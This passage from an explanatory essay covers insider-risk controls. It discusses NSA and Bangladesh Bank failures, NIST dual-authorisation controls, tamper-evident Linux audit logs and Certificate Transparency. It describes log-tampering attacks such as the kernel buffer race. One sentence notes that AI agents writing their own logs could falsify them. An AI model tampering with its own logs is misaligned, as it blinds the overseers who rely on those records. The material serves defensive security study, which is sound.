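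The two-person control in this audit applied to rooms, so it could stop one administrator from entering alone and removing a disk, but not from copying files over the network from his own desk. The auditors also found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites they visited. Two-stage authentication is a separate control that requires one person to prove his identity in two ways. It makes a stolen password less useful but does not stop an administrator who logs in as himself.

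The NSA also lacked records of who held special access. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had listed privileged users on a manually kept spreadsheet, which it no longer had. Its list of people authorised to move data on portable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so it rebuilt the list by making everyone reapply. The agency then reported the new total as a reduction, but nobody could verify this because it could not support its earlier estimate. Over the next year, the number rose.

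The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, that it was proud of its progress, and that no measure could remove all insider risk. The auditors agreed with the last point but maintained that the agency could have reduced the risk further with a proper plan. A redacted version of their report became public in June 2017 after a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017).

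The House Intelligence Committee noted that the NSA had still not completed four of its security initiatives in August 2016. It argued that a few fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. These included detecting the misuse of bulk-download tools, disabling portable drives for staff who did not need them, and requiring two people for transfers to such drives. The two-person rule would have added a check before documents left the NSA's control. It would have worked only if the second person examined what was being copied, because moving files was a normal part of Snowden's job.

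### Thirty-five orders from Bangladesh Bank

Banks send each other payment instructions through a messaging network called SWIFT. On 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's computers used its SWIFT credentials to send 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept dollar reserves. The orders were for transfers totalling $951 million to accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They passed SWIFT's authentication because the credentials were genuine.

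The New York Fed paid five orders, worth $101 million, and stopped the other 30, worth about $850 million. Banks recovered the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka. The other $81 million reached accounts at a bank in Manila, and most of it was withdrawn and moved through casinos. The Philippines had returned about $15 million by the end of 2016, which left Bangladesh Bank short about $66 million, or about 7 percent of what the thieves had tried to take.

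The thieves also attacked the bank's own records. Researchers at the defence company BAE Systems found that software they linked to the theft could delete records of orders from the local SWIFT database and tamper with the confirmations that the system normally printed. Bangladesh Bank's staff found that the printer was not working on Friday, 5 February, and assumed this was an ordinary fault. An intruder on the network cannot erase a page already printed, but here the compromised system controlled the printing, so the thieves could interfere with the paper record too.

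Weekends and a public holiday delayed the response further. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh. When the staff got messages printing again on Saturday and discovered the orders, the New York Fed was closed for its own weekend. The following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, and withdrawals from the accounts continued on Tuesday.

### The checks that stopped most of the money

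In July 2016 Das and Spicer of Reuters reported that the New York Fed had at first rejected all 35 orders because they lacked information about the banks that would handle the money. The thieves corrected the orders and resent them. The Fed then paid five but held the rest for review, partly because the Manila bank's branch was on Jupiter Street and "Jupiter" happened to be in the name of a company on a sanctions list.

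Chance also helped to stop the Sri Lankan payment. The thieves had misspelt "foundation" as "fandation" in the recipient's name, and Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked for an explanation.

The sanctions filter screened for forbidden recipients, and a clerk at Deutsche Bank noticed a spelling mistake. Neither check was meant to detect a stolen credential. They worked because the thieves did not control the computers or staff at the other banks. But a different street name and better spelling might have let much more of the money through, so the episode is poor evidence that the banks' routine controls were adequate.

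A more direct check would have been to confirm unusual orders by telephoning Bangladesh Bank on a number already on file. The bank would have needed someone on duty to answer. The 35 orders averaged about $27 million each. If each call cost $100 and a call about a false order always prevented a loss of that size, the calls would pay for themselves if about one in 270,000 of the orders checked was false. This estimate leaves out the cost of delaying genuine payments.

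### A valid credential and an unwilling owner

A valid credential shows that someone used it, but does not establish that its owner meant to approve the action. The New York Fed had good evidence that the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT connection, but thieves had sent them. A digital signature would not have shown that the bank approved the orders if the thieves could use the signing key. Snowden likewise presented a valid credential when he used a colleague's password.

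The problem was different when he used his own account. The NSA had correctly identified him and given him the access, but it did not know his purpose. Better authentication can help against stolen credentials, but protecting against employees who misuse their own accounts calls for limits on what one person may do.

The two cases also left different evidence. The thieves could delete Bangladesh Bank's local entries, but not the New York Fed's record of the orders it had received and the payments it had made. Investigators could use those records to establish the amounts and follow the money to the receiving banks. No outside party had a matching record of each document copied from the NSA, because copying a file, unlike transferring money between banks, does not involve another institution.

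A log is weak evidence when the person under suspicion controls it. A missing entry may mean that nothing happened, or that the suspect deleted it. An entry that clears him has little value if he could have written it himself, and one that names a colleague may only show that he used the colleague's password. Honest administrators also have reason to want protected logs, because without them they may be unable to prove that they did nothing wrong.

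The two cases also differ in what the victims could recover. Bangladesh Bank could recover money that was still in an account if the bank holding it acted in time and agreed to return it, but no one could restore the secrecy the NSA had lost.

### Four controls in the NIST catalogue

Separation of duties divides a job so that no one person can both commit a fraud and conceal it. For example, a clerk who enters new suppliers should not also approve payments to them or reconcile the bank statement. This safeguard differs from dual authorisation because an organisation can separate these duties without having two people approve every payment.

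The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Its control on separation of duties, AC-5, advises that the people who administer access should not also administer the audit function. Four others apply directly to these cases:

- AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve privileged commands or other actions that the organisation selects. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.
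- AU-9(2) requires the organisation to store audit records on a physically different system or component from the one it is auditing. The organisation decides how often to transfer them.
- AU-9(5) requires two people to approve the movement or deletion of audit records that the organisation selects.
- AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed a particular action. NIST calls this non-repudiation. Its examples include sending a message and approving a document.

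How well these controls protect an organisation depends on choices that NIST leaves to it. The NSA could have applied AC-3(2) to transfers to portable drives or only to server-room entry, and the protection would have been very different. Under AU-9(2), a bank could move its log to another machine once a night, but an intruder would then have the whole day to delete new entries. Sending each entry immediately would reduce that period to seconds.

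The controls also depend on one another. An intruder who has taken over the machine that enforces AU-9(5) may be able to delete records without anyone's approval, so the records also need to be stored where the intruder cannot reach them. It is harder still to keep a useful log when an attacker controls the machine that writes it. Digital signatures can support AU-10, but they are weak evidence if someone other than the owner could have used the signing key.

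NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls for federal systems, graded by how much harm a failure would cause. The baseline for the highest level includes AU-9(2) and AU-10. None of the baselines includes AC-3(2) or AU-9(5), so an organisation that wants dual authorisation generally has to add it.

### How much a second approver adds

Suppose a false payment needs two approvals and each approver has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is:

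0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

The second approver has made the payment a hundred times less likely to succeed. Now suppose both people use the same console, the computer on which they give their approval, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that an intruder controls it. The intruder can then supply both approvals. The payment succeeds if the console is compromised, or if it is sound and both approvers are corrupt:

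0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001) = 0.0050995, or about 0.51 percent

The shared console makes the failure about 51 times as likely. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the console, so a third approver on the same machine would barely reduce it. Separate consoles would help much more. If each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of compromise, the chance that one approval fails through either the person or the machine is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or 1.495 percent. The chance that both approvals fail is this number squared, or about 0.022 percent.

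The Bangladesh Bank theft shows the risk of relying on a shared machine to enter and approve payments. Banks commonly have one employee enter a payment and another approve it, but an intruder with both employees' credentials can do both. An intruder who controls the payment system can also hide the result. If the approver checks the payee on a separate device, or telephones the person who supposedly requested the payment, the intruder has to defeat that check too.

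### Delay, emergencies, habit and collusion

Two-person control takes up staff time. If each of the NSA's 1,000 administrators spent two hours a day on work that required a colleague to be present, the colleagues would spend 2,000 hours a day watching, equal to 250 people working eight-hour days. Organisations therefore usually require it only for a few dangerous actions. An administrator might restart a server alone but need approval to copy a million files to a portable drive. Software companies make a similar choice when they require a second engineer to review code before deployment.

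Waiting for a second approval can also cause harm, and NIST warns about dual authorisation where people must act at once to protect public safety or the environment. One answer is break-the-glass access, which lets a person act alone in an emergency and immediately alerts someone else. This suits actions that a reviewer can reverse, but the alert may arrive too late to stop a mass copy of secret documents. Emergency access should therefore cover only what the emergency requires. For example, an administrator restoring a failed server does not normally need to take copies of its files off the premises.

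People who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them. Suppose two approvers each have a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, and the second, when honest, signs without looking half the time. The false payment then gets through about 0.505 percent of the time, which is almost as bad as the shared console. Sending approvers fewer requests helps, as does showing them what is unusual about each one. An organisation can also insert harmless false requests to find out whether anyone is reading, although someone has to prepare and track them.

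Collusion also breaks the assumption that approvers act independently. If a corrupt approver has a one in ten chance of recruiting the second, the chance that both are corrupt rises from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder to arrange in advance, and choosing approvers from different departments makes it less likely that one manager can pressure both. An insider who has a colleague's credentials can supply the second approval himself, even if the colleague isn't corrupt. According to the House review, Snowden's colleagues gave him their credentials without knowing what he was doing.

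## Linux audit logs when the attacker controls the machine

On Linux, the administrator account, root, can change any file, including the audit log. An intruder who gains root access can therefore edit the record of how they got it. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a finding that investigators saw evidence of log tampering in 72 percent of the attacks they examined. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of attacker in mind when they doubted that a computer's own records could replace prevention.

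The log consists mainly of system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do things like open a file, start another program or send data over a network. An intruder has to make such calls before he gains root access, so the entries from the few seconds before that are often the ones an investigator needs most.

### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, proposed a method that takes little computation to protect entries written before an attacker takes over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the steps and three limits. A machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted computer doesn't need the method, because it can send each entry there. No method can make entries written after the takeover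 trustworthy, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. Cryptography can reveal that entries were deleted, but preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Their method works as follows:

1. The machine and a trusted auditor agree on a random starting key, K₁.
2. When an event occurs, the machine encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, producing a new fingerprint Yⱼ.
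3. The machine computes a MAC of that fingerprint with the current key. It stores the result, called a tag, beside the entry: Zⱼ = MAC(Kⱼ, Yⱼ).
4. It passes the key through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, to get the next key: Kⱼ₊₁ = H(Kⱼ).
5. It overwrites the old key, leaving no copy.

The result is forward security, meaning that someone who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. As a toy example, suppose the one-way function squares the key, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder. The starting key is 5, and an intruder gains root access to a web server just after it finishes the third entry.

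| Entry | Event | Key for the tag | Key left in memory | Can the intruder forge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web server starts an unfamiliar program | 5 | 25 | No |
| 2 | The program downloads a file | 25 | 9 | No |
| 3 | The file exploits a flaw in the kernel | 9 | 4 | No |
| 4 | Root opens the audit log | 4 | 16 | Yes |

The intruder finds the key 4 in memory. He can compute 16 and every later key, so he can forge the fourth entry and any after it. To change the third entry he needs the key 9, which the machine has erased. With numbers this small he could try all 77 possibilities and find that 2, 9, 68 and 75 all lead to 4. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The auditor kept the starting key and can recompute every key from it.

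If the intruder breaks in after the machine tags the third entry but before it erases the 9, he can forge that entry too.

Each tag covers a fingerprint of the whole chain, so the auditor can verify all the entries by checking the last tag. The intruder cannot remove the second entry and keep the third. He can delete the third and leave a log that ends after the second, but he cannot continue that log, because the next tag would need the key 9. For the same reason, he cannot add the closing entry that Schneier and Kelsey require at the end of a finished log. The auditor discovers the deletion when the machine next makes contact. The designer chooses how often that happens, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest matching it to how often one expects a break-in.

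The encryption also protects privacy. The machine derives each entry's encryption key from that entry's authentication key, so the auditor can give a colleague the key to read one entry without enabling her to alter it.

### The quarter-second before protection

Forward security protects a log entry only after the machine computes its tag. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that on Linux this happens some time after the event, not immediately, as designers had assumed for two decades.

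The kernel holds each new entry in a memory buffer for 25 to 250 milliseconds before a separate logging program collects and secures it. An intruder who gains root access during that time can remove the entries about the attack from the buffer. The logging program never receives them, so it builds a valid chain without them.

The team demonstrated this race attack by using one known flaw, Shellshock, to run commands on the machine remotely and another, in the kernel, to gain root access. Their program then intercepted the waiting log entries. The attack generated 176 log events, and the team measured how many it could intercept on machines ranging from idle to heavily loaded. According to Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, the wait grows with the load, so an attack that sets off a burst of activity gives the intruder more time. They write that the attack broke every existing secure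 logging system for Linux except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella's team had designed to resist it.

KennyLoggings moves the tagging into the kernel, which computes each entry's tag before the entry enters the buffer. An intruder can still delete the entry, but the key that signed it is gone, so the auditor will find a gap. Tagging adds 340 nanoseconds to each recorded system call, less than 1/70,000 of the shortest time an entry waits in the buffer. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports a total overhead of 8 to 11 percent for programs that generate many log entries.

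KennyLoggings adds more delay when several threads, or parallel streams of work, need to log at once, because they have to take turns using a single sequence of keys. In one of the team's tests, which read a single byte from a file, it made each read 20 to 48 percent slower, depending on the number of threads.

### One tag per entry or one for the whole log

KennyLoggings gives every entry its own tag and stores the tag in the clear. This allows truncation, in which an intruder deletes the latest entries and their tags, leaving a log whose remaining tags are all valid. Hoang and colleagues consider this only a delay in detection, because the auditor will notice at the next proper check. Paccagnella's team recommended asking the machine to sign a known message just before each audit. An intruder who has shortened the log no longer has the key needed to sign that message for its place in the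 shortened log. The remedy works if the auditor uses it every time.

Hoang and colleagues built a system called QuickLog2 that resists truncation without this step. It keeps a single running tag for the whole log and updates it with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Here are four-bit tags for the first three entries of the break-in:

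| Entry | Its own tag | Running tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0101 | 0101 |
| 2 | 1001 | 1100 |
| 3 | 0110 | 1010 |

The machine keeps only the latest running tag, 1010. To hide the third entry, the intruder must restore the previous value, 1100. He could compute it by XORing 1010 with the third entry's tag, 0110, but QuickLog2 never stored that tag, and he cannot recompute it without the erased key. Real tags are much longer, too long to guess. The order of the tags doesn't affect the XOR result, so an intruder could rearrange entries signed with the same key. QuickLog2 prevents this by using each key only once.

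A single tag also saves time and space. QuickLog2 signs a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings, and avoids the roughly 5 percent of extra storage that KennyLoggings needs for its tags. QuickLog2 has 48 bytes of secrets to protect, whereas KennyLoggings keeps 3.2 megabytes of secrets in memory because it computes 200,000 keys in advance to save time. An attacker may be able to infer some of those secrets from side effects such as timing.

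Hoang and colleagues built their system on AES, a widely used cipher, partly because NIST has approved it. US federal agencies must use NIST-approved cryptography, and KennyLoggings uses the algorithms BLAKE2 and SipHash, which NIST has not approved.

Checking the tags takes little computation in either case. Hoang and colleagues cite a study in which a web server produced an average of 2.76 million log events a day. KennyLoggings takes 529 nanoseconds to verify a 256-byte entry, so the auditor's computer could check a day's log in about a second and a half. A person reading one entry per second would need 32 days of continuous reading. Almost all of the auditor's work is therefore in interpreting the entries.

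The single running tag doesn't let the auditor identify which entries she can still trust. If an intruder changes one entry out of millions, the final tag no longer matches, and she learns only that something is wrong.

### Nitro's definition of a secure log

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that keeps a running tag and saves a copy of it from time to time. If Nitro saved 1100 unencrypted, the intruder could delete the third entry and restore that value, making truncation possible again. Nitro therefore encrypts each copy by XORing it with a secret mask that it uses only once. If the mask is 0111, the stored copy is 1011, and the intruder cannot recover 1100 from it. The auditor recomputes all the encrypted copies from the starting secrets and finds the last one that matches. The original entries up to that point are intact.

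The team defines forward authenticity through a game between an attacker and a logging system:

1. The attacker chooses the original entries, M₁, …, Mₙ.
2. The system picks random starting secrets, signs the entries and produces a final tag T, along with an encrypted running tag for every entry, X₁, …, Xₙ.
3. The attacker receives T, all the encrypted tags, the current key K, and the current state S, from which the system derives later keys.
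4. The attacker submits a log of his own, M′₁, …, M′ᵣ, with a tag T′.
5. The auditor uses the starting secrets to compute the correct tag for the submitted log, V.

The attacker wins if the auditor accepts a log in which he has changed or removed an original entry:

T′ = V, and either r < n or (M′₁, …, M′ₙ) ≠ (M₁, …, Mₙ)

The attacker's advantage is the probability that he wins, and a system is secure if this is negligible for any attacker with realistic computing power. Adding entries after Mₙ does not count as a win, since no system can ensure that a captured machine writes accurate entries. Letting the attacker choose the original entries and see every encrypted tag makes the test harder for the system than real conditions would be.

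KennyLoggings fails this test because the attacker can submit the first few entries with the tag already stored for them and win every time. Hoang and colleagues were more lenient because they allowed for a later check that would expose the shortened log. The game includes no such check, so truncation must be detectable from the log alone.

Nitro derives three values from the state S with a keyed function F whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. F(S, 0) becomes the next state, F(S, 1) the next key, and F(S, 2) the mask. The team proves that an attacker can win only by breaking the functions that produce the keys and tags or by guessing a tag. The tags have 64 bits, so a guess succeeds about once in 18 quintillion attempts.

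### How Nitro performed

The rest of Nitro's design is about speed. Nitro gave each of the test machine's 36 processor cores its own key, state and running tag, so no core had to wait for another. It runs in eBPF, a facility for loading small, automatically checked programs into a running kernel, so administrators do not have to rebuild the kernel as they do for KennyLoggings and QuickLog2. Nitro also shortens the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in a simulation of a mail server, compared with 850 for auditd, the standard Linux logging program. A signed entry stays protected while it waits in memory, so Nitro copies entries to disk less often.

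Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary software such as the Firefox browser and the Nginx web server. They measured the extra processor time that logging consumed. They also counted the share of entries each system lost under heavy load:

| Stress test | Nitro | eAudit | eAudit with tags added | QuickLog2 |
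|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 30.9% |
| Mail server | 0.4% | 1.9% | 35.7% | 93.9% |
| Web server | 0.5% | 0.9% | 34.6% | 95.2% |
| Continuous reading and writing | 2.2% | 4.9% | 52.1% | 98.0% |

eAudit is a fast logger without tamper-evident tags. Adding Nitro's cryptography to it made it lose far more entries, which supports the team's view that designers have to plan the logging and the cryptography together.

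The 31 to 98 percent losses that the team reports for rival systems come only from QuickLog2. The team did not run KennyLoggings because QuickLog2 had outperformed it in earlier tests. QuickLog2 relies on auditd, which discards entries when it cannot keep up, so auditd may explain much of the gap, rather than QuickLog2's signing method. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, who built eAudit, separately found that common Linux audit tools slowed programs by a factor of two to eight and lost most events under sustained load.

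Nitro's own developers ran the comparison. They had already tried 1,764 combinations of buffer settings on the seven stress tests used in it, which probably favoured Nitro. But Hoang worked on both QuickLog2 and Nitro, so unfamiliarity with QuickLog2 is unlikely to explain its poor results. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

The team also replayed two known attacks 20 times each and tampered with the logs. Nitro exposed the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. It saved an encrypted tag after every entry in this test, but in normal use it saves tags only occasionally, so an auditor would know less precisely where the tampering began.

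A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated events before signing them, for example when a program reads the same file again within a second. This reduces the load further, but the auditor cannot recover the discarded events. The team recommends the full version for banks, governments and critical infrastructure.

### Making the machine wait

None of these systems stops an intruder from wiping the disk. The auditor will know that the disk was wiped but will have lost the record of the attack. The log entries survive only if they are moved out of the intruder's reach before he takes control.

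Sending each log entry separately is slow. Ahmad and colleagues measured 90.4 microseconds to write one 512-byte block over a USB 3.0 connection. At that speed, writing 100,000 entries one by one would take about nine seconds, and a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries per second. Most systems therefore send entries in large batches, often tens of seconds apart.

The team's design, HardLog, stores the log on a small separate computer, where the monitored machine can add entries but not change old ones. When a program tries to start another program or change its permissions, HardLog pauses it until all entries so far are safe on the device, because attackers usually need one of these operations to take control. Programs can read files or send data without waiting, and HardLog secures those entries within 15 milliseconds. Ordinary software ran 6.3 percent slower on average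 with HardLog.

HardLog delays dangerous operations until it has safely logged them, as a gate would, but it applies no rule about which ones to allow, so an attack can continue once it has been recorded. If the system fails closed, a broken cable can stop the machine from starting programs.

Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, argue that 15 milliseconds is too long to leave log entries unprotected, because a simple attack on their computer overwrote entries in memory in about 5 milliseconds. Their system, OmniLog, makes every system call wait until its entry is safe. The wait is short because OmniLog first puts the entry in a protected area of main memory, which is much faster than an external device. The processor stops even the kernel from changing that area, and trusted software later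 copies the entries to protected storage. The average slowdown was 3.2 percent on Arm processors and 3.6 percent on x86 processors, the type in most PCs.

NoDrop also makes the machine wait. It uses a memory protection feature of Intel processors and guarantees that it loses no entries. Zhao and colleagues found that, on average, NoDrop added over ten times as much processor time as Nitro.

Logs kept in protected memory depend on the software that guards the memory, rather than on the kernel. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) criticises earlier designs for relying on large components with many places to attack, and proposes a smaller component. This applies Anderson's third requirement for a gate, that people must be able to analyse it completely, to a log.

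Designers can combine tags with protected storage. If the kernel signs each entry immediately and HardLog stores it within 15 milliseconds, the intruder can destroy only the last few entries, and the auditor can use the tags to judge how far to trust the rest.

### Events that never reach the log

All these systems protect only the entries that the kernel creates. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel and compared their system calls with seven sets of logging rules, including rules based on US Defense Department standards. The best set would have recorded, on average, 15.4 percent of an attack's calls. Five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40 percent of the attacks, although none of the programs was designed to avoid logging. Recording every call would close most of this gap, but with auditd it added up to 261 percent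 overhead to one common program. Nitro's tests covered 68 types of call.

Overload and crashes can also lose entries. If the kernel drops an entry before signing it, the tags still match and the auditor can't detect the loss. If the machine loses a signed entry, the check fails just as it would after a deliberate deletion. Ahmad and colleagues note that crashes cause such false alarms in tamper-evident systems and that administrators already receive too many. An intruder could exploit this by deleting his entries and then crashing the machine, hoping that someone will blame the crash.

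The auditor needs the starting secrets to check the tags, and anyone who has those secrets can forge the whole log. As with any MAC, the tags therefore cannot settle a dispute between the auditor and an administrator. Digital signatures avoid this problem, and the public logs used for web certificates go further by letting anyone inspect them.

Forward security also assumes that the machine had not been compromised when logging began. Someone who breaks in later cannot obtain the early keys, but an administrator may have had root access from the first day. He can copy the first key before the machine erases it and later rewrite the whole log. He can also change the logging software so that it records false entries from the start. AI agents that write their own logs raise the same problem. An organisation can reduce the risk by having someone else set up the machine and by denying its day-to-day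 administrators access to the kernel. The NSA's experience suggests that it is hard to limit the number of people with such privileges.

Schneier and Kelsey offer a partial defence for organisations with several machines. Each machine regularly sends the latest fingerprint of its log to the others, which record it in their own logs. These copies can reveal when an administrator has rewritten a log or an auditor has used the starting secrets to forge one.

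## Web certificates and public logs after DigiNotar

A certificate authority (CA) checks that an applicant controls a website and then signs a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. A browser accepts the certificate as proof of the site's identity if the CA is on the browser's list of trusted authorities.

Any CA on that list can issue a certificate for any site, even if the site's owner has never dealt with it. A thief with a false certificate who can intercept a user's traffic can therefore pose as the user's bank without triggering a browser warning. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch CA DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one of them to impersonate Google. The industry responded with public logs of certificates.

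### The intruder at DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the breach for the security company Fox-IT. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. He gained control of all eight CA servers.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate device that would use a key only after someone had inserted a smartcard protected by a PIN. But many of the keys were active during the intrusion, because DigiNotar's software used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. An intruder who controlled the server could then use them too. DigiNotar had no record of when the cards had been in the device. Fox-IT could rule out misuse only for the keys of a card-payment service whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in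 a vault throughout the intrusion.

The logs were stored on the compromised servers, where the intruder could edit them. One server logged nothing for about eight hours on 2 July, and another for more than six hours on 11 July. The CA software signed blocks of its log so that staff could check them later. Two files failed the check. The others passed, but the intruder could have copied the database and signed logs, issued some certificates and then restored the copies. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries did not rule out unauthorised activity.

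The logs also left out each certificate's serial number, which a CA needs in order to revoke it. The investigators found log entries for 531 false certificates but could find neither the certificate nor the serial number for 198 of them. On 1 September DigiNotar therefore changed the server that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, so that it approved only certificates on a list of known good ones. This change came seven weeks after the first false certificate and applied Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing by default.

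### Discovery and collapse

DigiNotar found the first false certificates itself. On 19 July its staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and the test turned up certificates with no matching record. DigiNotar revoked these and others it found over the next eight days, and believed it had dealt with the breach. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the government.

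The public learned of the breach 40 days later from a Gmail user in Iran. On 28 August he posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed when it blocked his connection to Google. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, and the one it received had failed. DigiNotar had missed this certificate in July and could not find its serial number in the management software. To revoke it, staff had to create a second certificate with the same number and revoke that.

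By then the attackers had been using the certificate for weeks. DigiNotar's server had received queries about it from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates the number of victims, because people can share an address or use more than one.

Nobody could reliably separate DigiNotar's good certificates from the bad ones. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post. DigiNotar had been officially registered to issue electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, but accreditation had not revealed its weak controls.

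### The signed promise to log

The hack motivated the introduction of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is one of several organisations that run the public logs. The scheme usually works as follows:

1. The CA checks the applicant and sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs.
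2. Each log's operator returns a signed receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp. It is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, commonly 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps in the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature and the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.
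5. Monitors, which are services that read the logs, look for new certificates and alert the owners of the sites named in them.

Browser enforcement in step 4 makes logging compulsory in practice and gives the scheme a gate as well as an audit log. The gate runs on the visitor's computer, where the CA cannot switch it off. It checks only for evidence of logging, so a false certificate with two valid timestamps gets through.

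If an operator issues a timestamp but never adds the certificate to the log, anyone who has the certificate can ask for proof that it is there. Once the deadline has passed, the operator's signature on the timestamp is evidence that it broke its promise. The omission goes undetected unless someone obtains the certificate and asks for that proof.

### Proving that a certificate is in the log

A log with hundreds of millions of entries is too large for a browser to download. Certificate Transparency therefore uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints of the entries in pairs until only one remains. This last fingerprint is the root, and the operator signs it together with the log's length to make a checkpoint.

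The toy function from the hash chain can build a small tree: multiply the left fingerprint by 31, add the right one, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a log has eight certificates with these fingerprints:

| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Certificates 1 to 8 | 12, 45, 7, 88, 23, 61, 34, 50 |
| Pairs | 29, 14, 95, 37 |
| Groups of four | 40, 72 |
| Root | 51 |

A shop wants to prove that its certificate, number 6, is in the log. The verifier can compute the fingerprint 61 from the certificate and already has the signed root, 51. The shop supplies three more fingerprints: 23 for certificate 5, 37 for the pair 7 and 8, and 40 for the first four certificates. The verifier then works up the tree:

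- 31 × 23 + 61 = 774, which leaves 95.
- 31 × 95 + 37 = 2982, which leaves 72.
- 31 × 40 + 72 = 1312, which leaves 51.

The result matches the root, so the certificate is in the log. These three fingerprints are an inclusion proof. A certificate with the fingerprint 62 in the same place would give 82 instead of 51. With a real hash function, nobody could find substitute values that made that certificate's result match the root.

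Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of eight entries (2³) needs three fingerprints, and a log of a billion (slightly less than 2³⁰) needs 30. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 fingerprint, those 30 take up 960 bytes.

### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

An inclusion proof covers one entry at one moment. A consistency proof shows that a later log still contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose a monitor saved a checkpoint when the log had only six certificates. The root then combined 40, for the first four, with 95, for the fifth and sixth:

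31 × 40 + 95 = 1335, which leaves 74.

The log now has eight certificates, and its root is 51. The operator sends the monitor three fingerprints, 40, 95 and 37. The monitor combines 40 and 95 to get the old root, 74. It then combines 95 and 37 to get 72, and 40 and 72 to get the new root, 51. Both roots therefore cover the same first six certificates. If the operator had since changed certificate 2, the first group's fingerprint would no longer be 40, and with a real hash function no single set of values would produce both roots.

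The tree-based log comes from Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest, so they required the operator to prove that an entry was present and that earlier entries had not been changed. Public logs of server software now use the same structure.

### Two histories and the witnesses who compare them

A dishonest operator can still keep two trees. In the example, the operator could show monitors the tree above and show a victim's browser a second tree, with root 10, in which a false certificate with the fingerprint 19 replaces number 6. The proofs work within each tree, and each reader sees a log that only grows. Someone can detect the fraud only by comparing the two checkpoints and finding two different signed roots for a log of the same length.

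Outside witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness keeps the latest checkpoint it has signed and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next, so an honest witness follows only one history. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, distinguishes witnesses from mirrors, which also store and publish a copy of the log. A witness is cheap to run because it stores very little data, but it cannot supply an entry that the operator refuses to publish.

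Requiring more witness signatures can make it harder for an operator to get browsers to accept two conflicting histories. Suppose there are five witnesses and a browser requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so both histories can be accepted only if some witness signs both. If the browser requires only two signatures, the operator can show one history to two honest witnesses and the other to two more. In general, with n witnesses and q required signatures, any two groups of q share at least 2q − n witnesses. Requiring more signatures makes certificates bigger and may delay them.

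Benjamin and colleagues advise monitors to compare the checkpoints held by every signer that browsers accept. This takes little work, because honest signers all have the same tree and the monitor needs to read its entries only once. Certificate Transparency, as browsers now enforce it, relies on timestamps from the log operators and does not require witness signatures.

### Permission from the site's owner

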